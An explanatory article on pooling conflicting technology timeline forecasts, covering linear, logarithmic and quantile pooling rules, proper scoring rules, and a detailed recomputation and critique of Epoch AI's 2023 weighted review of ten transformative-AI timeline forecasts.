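# Combining conflicting technology timeline forecasts: pooling rules, weights and the track record of forecasting methods

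## Forecasts of a date and how they can be averaged

A technology timeline forecast is a set of probabilities for when a milestone will arrive, such as a fusion plant that sells electricity, a battery below a certain price, or a machine that can do any human job. Forecasters use very different methods, and their results for the same technology can be decades apart. One common response is to average the forecasts, but this can be done in more than one way, and the choice of method can change the resulting date by many years.

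### A curve, not a date

A full forecast gives, for every year t, the probability F(t) that the milestone has arrived by then. Statisticians call this curve a cumulative distribution, and it can only rise or stay flat. The year in which it crosses 50% is the median, and the year in which it crosses 25% is the 25% quantile. In February 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gave a 25% probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human-level abilities in all areas) by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The 25% quantile was therefore 2029 and the median 2033. Reporting only the median would leave out the 50% probability that lies after 2033.

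Few people have a full probability curve in mind, so surveys build one from a few points. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a gamma curve (a flexible shape with two parameters) to the three points. Half of the respondents were given years and filled in probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities and filled in years. The two formats should in principle produce the same forecast, but the median for machines that outperform humans at every task was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. The team did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

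A curve also softens the problem of near misses. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecaster who thought an event likely by a deadline gets a bad score even if it happens just a week late, say on 14 July instead of 7 July. A curve gives a probability for every date, so it can show that the forecast was off by only a week.

If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, their curve should level off below 100%. If it levels off below 50%, the forecast has no median. Fitted gamma curves always rise to 100% eventually, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some respondents may not believe the milestone is certain to arrive. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes a poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when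 superintelligence would arrive. A quarter of those who replied chose "never".

### Why the forecasts conflict

On how to judge the future of AI, Grace and colleagues write that "there are no established methods of making them well", and so people combine several noisy ones. Five families come up again and again:

- In trend extrapolation, a forecaster continues a measured series, such as computing power per dollar, until it crosses some threshold.
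- An explicit model splits the arrival into parts (how much computation the task needs, how fast budgets grow) and derives a date from estimates of the parts.
- Base rates give the outside view: the forecaster sets the details aside and asks how often comparable things have happened.
- Expert elicitation means asking specialists, in a structured way, for their own probabilities.
- Forecasting contests and platforms collect probabilities from many people, often generalists, and score them once the answers are known.

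Some of the conflict between methods comes from different evidence and different assumptions. In a review by the research group Epoch AI, a model that compares future computing budgets with the computation behind biological intelligence had a median of 2052 for transformative AI. Another model, which starts from the fact that people have tried to build such a machine for decades, with growing resources, and have not yet succeeded, had a median later than 2100. Each model left out most of what the other relied on, and neither contained an arithmetic error. An average is at least a reasonable way to summarise that sort of disagreement.

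Forecasts that seem to conflict are sometimes about different events that share a name. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the creation of the first capable system, its wide deployment, and its measurable effects on the economy or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right.

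Similarly worded questions can produce very different forecasts. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The median forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain it. They suspect a framing effect but list other possible causes, such as that only the task question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that only the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs.

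Averaging a forecast about capability with one about deployment doesn't give a forecast of either. Both first need to be restated in terms of the same milestone, for instance by adding to the capability forecast an estimate of the lag between the first capable system and its wide use. This will not remove all of the conflict. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines.

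### Three ways to average

The simplest rule averages the probabilities, year by year:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t)

The linear opinion pool, or linear pool, is the weighted average w₁F₁ + … + wₙFₙ, where F₁ to Fₙ are the individual forecasts. The weights w₁ to wₙ are zero or more and sum to one, and equal weights give each forecast 1/n. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, in *Forecast combinations* (2022), trace the pool back at least to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961. Stone had in mind a group that must decide together and whose members agree about what they want but not about the probabilities. One can think of the pool as drawing one forecast at random, with chances equal to the weights, and believing it. Surveys of AI researchers have used the pool with equal weights. For example, the headline curve in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is the mean of the respondents'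 individual curves.

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, rather than the weighted arithmetic mean used in the linear pool, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three possible outcomes, such as sun, cloud and rain. One expert's probabilities are 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other's are 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%, while the linear pool gives 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool can be calculated more simply by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds, and converting the result back into a probability.

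Quantile averaging fixes a probability and averages the dates. If one forecast reaches 50% in 2035 and another in 2055, the pooled median is 2045. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes the linear pool as averaging the curves vertically and quantile averaging as averaging them horizontally, on a graph with years along the bottom. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows how much the results can differ by pooling two bell curves, centred on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities gives two humps, while averaging the quantiles gives a single hump that moves from one centre to the other as the weights change.

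Two invented forecasts of one milestone illustrate all three rules. In the fast forecast, the probability that the milestone has been reached rises by 5 percentage points a year for 18 years and then stays at 90%, leaving a 10% chance that it is never reached. In the slow forecast, the probability rises by 1 percentage point a year for 70 years and then stays at 70%. Each forecast has a weight of one half.

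| | Fast | Slow | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 50% | 10% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| Within 20 years | 90% | 20% | 55% | 60% | 33% |
| Within 50 years | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| Ever | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82% | 70% |
| Median wait | 10 years | 50 years | 17 years | 17 years | 30 years |

In the first row, the linear pool is 30%, halfway between 50% and 10%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, which is 1 to 3, or 25%. Quantile averaging averages the dates at which the two forecasts reach the same probability. The fast forecast reaches 17% after a little over 3 years and the slow one after about 17 years, so the pooled forecast reaches 17% after 10 years. The slow forecast never rises above 70%, so the pooled curve stops there.

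The linear and logarithmic pools have the same median here only because there are two forecasts with equal weights. In that case, both pools reach 50% on the date when the two forecasts' probabilities add up to 100%.

The figures in the logarithmic column depend on treating "within 10 years?" and "within 20 years?" as separate yes-or-no questions. Applying the same rule to the probability of each single year, with "never" as one more outcome, and then rescaling would give a ten-year figure of 39% instead of 25%. The fast forecast gives zero probability to the years between 19 and 70, and multiplying by zero removes those years from the pool, however likely the slow forecaster thought them. A published "logarithmic pool" of timelines is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which calculation its makers used.

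Results from real surveys also depend somewhat on the pooling rule. Zhang and colleagues pooled the curves of 289 researchers in two ways, once by averaging the probabilities and once by taking the median of each gamma parameter. The 50% year stayed close to 2060 under both rules, but the second produced a steeper curve, with less probability on very early and very late dates. This difference matters to someone planning for an early arrival, but hardly to someone who needs only the median.

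### Keeping score

Judging which pooled forecast is better requires outcomes and a way to score the forecasts against them. One criterion is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 20% chance, about one in five should occur. But someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated and of little use, so statisticians also look for sharpness, meaning probabilities concentrated on few outcomes. Following earlier work, Wang and colleagues say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

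A scoring rule puts both into one number, but the obvious rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happens, rewards exaggeration. In an example from Neyman, a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports this honestly, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects 0.70. Under a *proper* scoring rule, honesty gives the best score on average.

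The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Neyman sums the squares over all outcomes, which doubles the penalty for a yes-or-no event. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it is zero at best and otherwise negative. In the weather example, both rules give the false claim of certainty a worse expected score than the honest report. The expected Brier penalty, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.46 for the honest report and 0.60 for the exaggerated one. The expected logarithmic score is −0.80 for the honest report and minus infinity for the exaggerated one, because it claims certainty but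 has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Here are the ten-year probabilities from the invented example, scored both ways:

| Probability within 10 years | Brier, if it arrives | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it arrives | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Slow, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Linear pool, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
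| Logarithmic pool, 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Quantile averaging, 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 | −1.79 | −0.18 |

The two scores treat very small probabilities differently. If the slow forecaster had given 1% instead of 10% and the milestone had still arrived, the Brier penalty would have grown only from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score would have doubled in size, from −2.30 to −4.61.

A single outcome proves little about a forecast, because an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. Scores become informative over many settled questions, which timeline forecasts lack. A ten-year forecast takes up to ten years to settle, and a forecast of AGI may take far longer. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

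### Two choices

Some statisticians recommend pooling forecasts by averaging their quantiles, and others advise against it. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* suggests treating the choice as an empirical question for each application.

The other decision is how to set the weights. They can be equal, reflect somebody's judgment of each method, or be based on past scores. Carvalho and Larson (2012) caution in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* that past success does not necessarily predict future success. Their proposal needs no track record because it gives more weight to opinions that are close to the others. Three experts at 90%, 5% and 20% then pool to 32%, compared with a plain average of 38%. This helps if the outlier is wrong, but makes the forecast worse if the outlier is the only expert who has understood the technology.

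The weights can matter more than the pooling rule. In the invented example, raising the weight of the slow forecast from one half to three quarters changes the median wait to 37 years under the linear pool, 32 under the logarithmic pool and 40 under quantile averaging. The linear pool's median rises by 20 years, compared with the 13 years added by switching from the linear pool to quantile averaging with equal weights.

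## Epoch's 2023 review: ten AI forecasts pooled with staff weights

On 17 January 2023, Epoch AI published *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), which pools ten forecasts of transformative or general AI and shows every weight. Eight members of Epoch's staff weighted the forecasts by how much they trusted each one.

Five of the forecasts came from explicit models, and the other five were judgments by individuals or groups, who may well have looked at the models first. Epoch pooled the two sets separately because it regarded a model as something that helps a person form a prior (an opinion held before all the evidence is in) and a judgment as closer to a posterior (the opinion held afterwards). The pooled median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments.

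### The ten forecasts

Staff gave most weight to two models: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, or bio anchors, which works from computing budgets, and Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, which works from the decades of failed attempts. The other three are less well known:

- The insights-based model starts from a guess at the share of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. It then assumes that discoveries keep coming at a steady rate, which its makers estimated from the record since 1945.
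- The whole brain emulation model is about a different technology, a computer simulation of an entire human brain. Its author estimated when there would be enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, good enough brain scans and enough neuroscience, and took the date of whichever came last.
- The phase transitions model builds on Robin Hanson's work on how many times the world economy doubled between one mode of production and the next. Getting from there to AI takes a further guess about whether AI will cause the next change.

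Epoch AI printed these figures for the models:

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
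| Linear pool | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

The semi-informative priors, insights and phase transitions models are all outside-view models. Together they have 47% of the weight, and each puts about 80% or more of its probability after 2100. This is why the pool does not reach 90% until 3022.

Three of the judgment-based forecasts came from groups and two from individuals. For its 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences and got 738 responses. The Metaculus forecast of 11 October 2022 drew on 314 forecasters. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong results in earlier contests, contributed the third. The individual forecasts came from Cotra, who gave her personal view two years after bio anchors, and Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

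| Judgment | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Cotra | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Epoch revised the Samotsvety row after first publishing it. Epoch had asked for an update, and Samotsvety (2023) met on 21 January and produced much shorter timelines. In *#7* of their newsletter Future Matters, van der Merwe and Stafforini give the forecast as roughly 32% by 2042 before the update and 50% by 2041 after it. Samotsvety, the source that staff trusted most, had made the earlier forecast in September 2022, four months before the update. Epoch attributed much of the change to a shift within the team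 from outside-view to inside-view models.

For the new forecast, Atkinson fitted a curve to each Samotsvety member's answers and combined the curves. This gave a median of 2043, slightly later than Samotsvety's own 2041. The row was therefore already a pool before it entered Epoch's larger one.

### From trust to a pooled curve

Staff members gave a probability that each model's assumptions and method were "essentially accurate" and, for each judgment, a probability that the forecaster was well calibrated on this problem. Epoch rescaled each person's answers to sum to one, then took the plain average across the eight people.

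Rescaling the weights to sum to one discards the probability that every model is wrong. If a staff member thinks bio anchors has a 20% chance of being essentially right, semi-informative priors 10%, and the other models none, the weights become two thirds and one third, and the remaining 70% is dropped. Epoch warned readers not to take the weights as exact credences. It described them as a rough picture of relative trustworthiness, and added that the pools did not necessarily reflect its staff's all-things-considered views on timelines.

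Epoch then turned each forecast into a full curve. Most sources gave probabilities for only a few years, so Epoch fitted a gamma distribution to these points and read the missing values off it, as AI Impacts had done for its survey.

Karnofsky's row shows how much can depend on this step. Karnofsky had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch first treated "more than 10%" as exactly 10% when fitting the curve. A reader pointed out that this was bound to give too low a figure, so Epoch refitted the curve to the 2060 and 2100 points alone. The new curve reaches 10% in 2024 and 24% in 2030. Both numbers are consistent with what Karnofsky wrote, but someone who expected a 24% chance by 2030 would be unlikely to describe it as "more than 10%" by 2036. Epoch cautioned that the extrapolation would probably miss important parts of Karnofsky's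 view.

Epoch then used a different pooling rule for each set. For the models it chose the linear pool, because each model starts from its own assumptions and the overall probability can be split up accordingly:

P(TAI) = P(model 1's assumptions) × P(TAI, given model 1's assumptions) + … + P(model n's assumptions) × P(TAI, given model n's assumptions)

TAI stands for transformative AI, and the staff weights serve as the probabilities of the assumptions. The formula is exact only if exactly one set of assumptions is true. Epoch combined the judgments using the weighted geometric mean of odds, which it regarded as best practice among forecasters. It reasoned that the people who made these judgments had already considered everything they knew, so the task was to combine their information.

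### Checking the sums

The linear pool is easy to recompute from the printed figures. For 2050:

0.50 × 47 + 0.28 × 11 + 0.03 × 8 + 0.03 × 25 + 0.16 × 8 = 28.85

That is about 29%, and the same calculation gives 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100. Epoch published 27%, 8% and 54%, respectively. The 2030 figure is the strangest, because 8% is the highest of the five models' probabilities for that year. An average of the printed numbers could equal 8% only if bio anchors had all the weight.

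The discrepancy arises because Epoch averaged the fitted curves, not the printed numbers. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but in general not through three, as Adamczewski (2024) pointed out about the AI Impacts surveys in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* For bio anchors, the least-squares gamma curve starting in 2023 gives about 12%, 43% and 81%, where the table has 8%, 47% and 78%. Using the fitted values in the sum, and leaving the other four models as printed, produces roughly 8.5%, 27% and 53%. Epoch's curve may have differed a little, for instance if it started in another year, but a poor fit for this one model would account for most of the discrepancy.

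Adamczewski found that the choice of curve made only a small difference to the pooled survey results, even though some individual fits were terrible. One fit turned a respondent's 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. A bad fit hardly matters among the hundreds or thousands of curves in a survey, but it could matter much more in Epoch's pool, where a single curve carries half of the weight.

Two of the printed weights also differ slightly from the averages of the eight staff members' figures, which are 0.52 rather than 0.50 for bio anchors and 0.14 rather than 0.16 for phase transitions. Correcting both raises the recomputed figure for 2050 by less than a percentage point. The judgment pool's recomputed figures are closer to the published ones. Its printed rows give 24%, 57% and 88%, compared with the published 25%, 57% and 88%.

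### How much the weights matter

Epoch published each staff member's weights under a number, so it is possible to see what the model pool would have been if one of them had decided alone. These are the most extreme cases, calculated from the printed probabilities:

| Weights | On bio anchors | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 3 | 0.83 | 7% | 41% | 69% |
| Staff average | 0.50 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
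| Equal weights | 0.20 | 4% | 20% | 44% |
| Respondent 5 | 0.14 | 5% | 16% | 33% |

Respondents 3 and 5 worked at the same organisation and weighted the same five models. Respondent 3's weights put the median arrival date for transformative AI before 2070, while Respondent 5's weights give a two-thirds chance that it will not have arrived by 2100.

Nearly all of this comes from one disagreement about how far to trust the inside view. Bio anchors gives a probability of 47% by 2050 and semi-informative priors gives 11%, so moving ten points of weight from semi-informative priors to bio anchors adds 3.6 points to the pooled forecast. Epoch described its team as split between those who weighted the inside and outside views equally and those who preferred the inside view. That description fits seven of the eight respondents, but Respondent 5 put 79% of the weight on the outside-view models.

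The result of equal weighting depends on which models are included, so it isn't a neutral choice. Three of the five models take the outside view, which gives that approach 60% of the weight. If Epoch had left out the insights-based model, which its staff had little trust in, equal weights would have given 23% by 2050 instead of 20%.

The pooled probability from the judgment-based forecasts is much less sensitive to the choice of weights. Each staff member's weights give a probability by 2050 of between 54% and 59%, and equal weights give 53%. The staff agreed no better on these weights, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.55 for Samotsvety and from 0.05 to 0.47 for Cotra. But Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra were all at 60% or slightly above for 2050, so moving weight among them changes the pooled probability very little.

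Epoch AI warned that the model pool was sensitive to the weights and "even more so to choice of aggregation methodology". At the three dates in the table, however, the weights matter more. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the models, with the average weights, lowers the 2050 figure from 29% to 24% and leaves the 2100 figure at 51%. Switching from Respondent 3's weights to Respondent 5's changes the results far more. The warning makes more sense for rules that average dates. The insights-based model has a median later than the year 3000, so even a 3% weight would add at least 28 years to a pooled median that would otherwise be 2052.

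### Objections and replies

Epoch's website let readers enter their own weights. The review was well received, and Van der Merwe and Stafforini called it the best existing summary of what people knew about AI timelines. Most criticisms were about what an average of these particular forecasts could mean.

Epoch itself noted that the sources were not all forecasting the same event. Samotsvety's milestone was a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine, against a human from the top 5% who can consult experts. The brain emulation model gives a date for emulating a brain, and the phase transitions model gives a date for a new kind of economy. Epoch advised "an extra pinch of salt" but did not convert the forecasts to a common milestone. The weights cannot correct for these differences, because they measure trust in a source,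 not how far its milestone is from transformative AI.

Sevilla (2023) announced the review on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Literature review of TAI timelines*. A reader with the username Daniel_Eth asked whether a linear average made sense when some forecasts implied different paths to the same end, such as brain emulation. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already implicitly allowed for brain emulation. Daniel_Eth maintained that the path was basically disjunctive, meaning that AI could arrive by either route.

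The objection is a good one. Bio anchors gives 47% by 2050 and brain emulation 25%. An equal average of the two is 36%, which is lower than bio anchors alone, even though a second route should not make success less likely. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one had worked by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. They are not fully independent, and Epoch noted that AI from another source would weaken the incentive to emulate brains. Sevilla's reply works for semi-informative priors, which makes no assumption about the route, but not for bio anchors, which is about training machine-learning systems and holds half of the weight. In practice the problem had little effect on the pooled forecast, because staff gave brain emulation only 3% of the weight.

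Other readers worried that the forecasters had influenced one another. Lizka, a forum user, wanted it to be easier to tell how independent the approaches were, and assumed that the Metaculus forecast already drew on the models and other people's views. Another reader argued that Cotra and Karnofsky had heavily influenced each other in conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety had both incorporated bio anchors. This reader saw the result as an echo chamber that justified giving the outside view much more weight.

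There was some evidence for this at the time. *Deference on AI timelines*, an October 2022 survey of 91 forum users, asked whose timelines they deferred to and grouped the names into clusters because some of them held highly correlated views. Similarly, Epoch staff who trusted bio anchors also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast, which Cotra had derived from the same model. The fact that three judgments agree on about 60% by 2050 is therefore weaker support than agreement among three separate investigations would be. For the same reason, the judgment pool's narrow range, from 53% to 59%, is a poor measure of how uncertain the forecast is.

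Vasco Grilo responded to the 44-year gap between the two pools' medians by noting that their midpoint was 2067 and asking how much weight Epoch would give each type of forecast. Epoch had not set any weights. Averaging the two pools equally would give 42% by 2050 and 71% by 2100, with a median around 2060. But if the judgments already reflect the models, this average counts the models twice.

Finally, staff did not compute any of the weights from scored forecasts, though track records influenced them informally. Staff marked down the brain emulation model partly because its projections of computing power had not come true. They also knew and trusted the forecasting of Metaculus and Samotsvety. Epoch acknowledged that Metaculus had a good general record but that its accuracy on long-term AI questions was unclear.

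It is unclear how much a strong general forecasting record should count on AI questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, whose participants included superforecasters, people with outstanding results in earlier contests. It notes limited evidence that their accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI or to long-range questions. As of October 2022, these superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Samotsvety, which also has an impressive record, gave 28% to its own milestone by the same year. The milestones differ, but probably not by enough to explain a factor of 28. Since both groups have strong records, a rule of trusting proven forecasters does not settle which should get more weight.

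### What Epoch did next

Epoch wrote that it hoped to revisit the review as new models and forecasts appeared, but it seems to have made no updates beyond the early corrections to the Samotsvety and Karnofsky rows. The latest entries in *The future of AI*, Epoch's list of its forecasting work, run from November 2025 to July 2026 and include no new edition of the review.

Epoch has since focused on building its own models. In May 2023 it released the Direct Approach, an interactive model with a default median of 2036 for transformative AI. A later model, GATE, simulates the economics of AI automation and has more than forty parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Each model shows what follows from one set of assumptions, without weighing rival methods against each other, so neither replaces the review.

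The research group Convergence Analysis published a newer collection in 2024, *Timelines to transformative AI*. It compares surveys, forecasting platforms, individuals and models, and finds that most recent medians were 10 to 40 years away. It describes some sources as better evidence than others but gives them no numerical weights.

Some of Epoch's inputs are now out of date. Its table still lists medians of 2059 for the AI Impacts survey and 2039 for Metaculus, but the newer medians are 2047 and 2033.

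## When to average probabilities and when to use another rule

The right pooling rule depends on why the forecasts differ. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, gives the example of two experts who assign an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of about 3.2%. The essay calls this a bad answer and favors the plain average, 5.5%. The average is right if one of the experts has the correct probability and nobody can tell which. But if each expert holds a different piece of evidence, neither has the correct probability, and the best estimate may lie outside the range from 1% to 10%.

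### Exactly one right model

Epoch justifies pooling its models linearly with the law of total probability, but this argument holds only if exactly one of the models is right. The law divides the milestone's arrival into cases (it arrives and model 1 is right, it arrives and model 2 is right, and so on) and adds their probabilities, so the cases must not overlap or leave anything out.

Epoch's rescaling drops the case in which every model is wrong, which can matter a lot. Suppose someone accepts Epoch's relative weights but thinks there is a 40% chance that all five models are wrong. The models then contribute 0.6 × 29%, or 17 percentage points, to the probability of transformative AI by 2050. The total could be anywhere from 17% to 57%, depending on the probability this person assigns to transformative AI by 2050 if all five models are wrong.

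### Separate routes

The condition also fails if two models can both be right, as bio anchors and the brain emulation model could be. If their routes are independent and have chances of 47% and 25% of succeeding by 2050, the chance that at least one succeeds is the 60% already mentioned. A weighted average would reach 60% only with a weight of 1.6 on bio anchors and −0.6 on brain emulation.

If the two routes are not independent, the combined probability could be as low as 47%, if emulation succeeds only when machine learning does too, or as high as 72%, if the two never succeed together. It depends on how likely emulation is if machine learning has not delivered by 2050. Epoch AI suggested that the emulation model might be read as a forecast for the case in which other methods fail or are very slow. Read that way, it gives 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.25, which is again 60%, without assuming independence.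 However, slow progress in computing would hold back both routes, so 25% may be too high for that case.

The solution is to combine the routes before pooling. Someone who trusted both models could replace them with a single forecast of 60% and give it their joint weight of 0.53. Epoch's linear pool for 2050 would then rise from 29% to 37%. Epoch's staff had little faith in the emulation model, so 37% overstates what they would have concluded, but the example shows how much misreading the relationship between two models can change a pooled forecast.

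When a model's requirements must *all* be met, their probabilities multiply. The emulation model, with its four prerequisites, is built this way. If two independent requirements have probabilities of 47% and 25%, the probability of meeting both is 12%. The same two numbers would give 36% if they came from equally credible rival theories, and 60% if they described independent alternative routes.

### The linear pool's guarantee

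The linear pool also has a property that holds whether or not any model is right. Its probability for an outcome x is a sum of terms wᵢpᵢ(x), none of which can be negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

P(x) ≥ wᵢpᵢ(x)

Taking logarithms gives

ln P(x) ≥ ln pᵢ(x) − ln(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the pool's logarithmic score. It can therefore be at most ln(1/wᵢ) below the score of any source i, including the one that turns out to be best. The largest possible shortfall is 0.69 for a source with half the weight, 1.61 for one with a fifth, and 3.51 for one with 3%.

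The actual shortfall is usually smaller, because the other sources also give the outcome some probability. The emulation model gave a 63% chance that transformative AI would arrive between 2050 and 2100, the highest of Epoch's five models, and the linear pool gives 22%. If it does arrive then, the pool's score will be 1.04 worse than the emulation model's, compared with a maximum shortfall of 3.51 for a model with a 3% weight.

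The logarithmic pool has no such floor. If one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it one in a million, the equally weighted logarithmic pool gives 0.1%, compared with 25% under the linear pool. A single overconfident forecast of zero makes the pooled probability zero, even if everyone else considers the event likely. Timeline forecasts are especially prone to this problem because people sometimes insist that a technology cannot arrive before a certain year.

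### Too much spread

The price of this protection is a wide forecast. If source i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the pooled mean is μ, the variance of the linear pool is

σ² = Σwᵢσᵢ² + Σwᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first term is the average of the sources' own variances, and the second measures how far their means lie apart. Consider two bell-shaped forecasts with means of 2040 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. With equal weights, the pooled variance is 25 + 100 = 125, so the standard deviation is about 11 years. Most of the pooled uncertainty comes from the disagreement. (The formula needs finite means and variances, so it cannot be applied to a forecast in which the milestone may never arrive.)

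This extra spread is appropriate if the forecasts are rival theories, but excessive if the forecasters are well calibrated and have different information. Suppose an event has a 50% base rate, and two perfectly calibrated forecasters each see a separate clue and say either 80% or 20%. If the clues are independent given the outcome, each "80%" multiplies the odds by four. When both forecasters say 80%, the correct odds are therefore 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but the linear pool gives 80%. When both say 20%, the pool gives 20% instead of the correct 6%.

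This is an instance of a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that differences between forecasts, which are usually the reason for combining them, also inflate the spread of the pooled forecast.

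Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) suggest in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that the linear pool does well in practice because pooling tends to widen forecasts, which helps when the individual forecasts are too narrow. Experts' forecasts often are too narrow, but pooling doesn't always widen them by the right amount. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that the linear pool can remain overconfident if the experts are overconfident and agree with each other.

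A forecaster with enough past outcomes can measure the excess spread and remove it. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed linear pool averages the probabilities and then passes the result through an adjustable curve. Depending on its settings, the curve leaves the average unchanged, pushes it towards 0 or 1, or pulls it away from them.

Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, tested pooling rules on simulated forecasts of when something happens, in their case the first hard frost of the autumn. Each year's frost date depended on two hidden factors plus chance, and each of two sources knew one of the factors. With 1,000 past years for fitting, the linear pool was too spread out even in scenarios where both sources were unbiased and about equally informative. It still easily beat either source alone, and the beta-transformed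 pool did better than the linear pool.

With 20 past years of data, the beta-transformed pool became overconfident, because three fitted parameters were too many for so little data. Pooling still helped when the sources were about equally good, but when one was much better, every pooling method in the comparison did worse than using that source alone. Nobody has even 20 settled forecasts of transformative AI, so there are too few to fit a correction this way.

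### The rivals

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that, when its weights sum to one, forecasters who accept the same new evidence get the same result whether they update before or after pooling. The evidence multiplies each forecaster's probability of outcome x by the same factor L(x) before rescaling, so the weighted geometric mean is also multiplied by L(x). Statisticians call such a rule externally Bayesian. The linear pool lacks this property if its weights stay fixed.

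A different advantage of the linear pool is that its probability for an event depends only on the probabilities the sources gave that event. Therefore, unlike with the logarithmic pool, pooling the sources' cumulative probabilities gives the same result as pooling their probabilities for each year and adding up the results.

**Extremizing.** In the example with two clues, the geometric mean of odds is no better than the linear pool, because both rules average two forecasts of 80% to 80%. An extremizing rule raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In the example, a power of two gives the correct answer by turning odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. If both forecasters had seen the same clue, 80% would already have been correct and the right power would be one. The right power depends on how much of their information the forecasters share.

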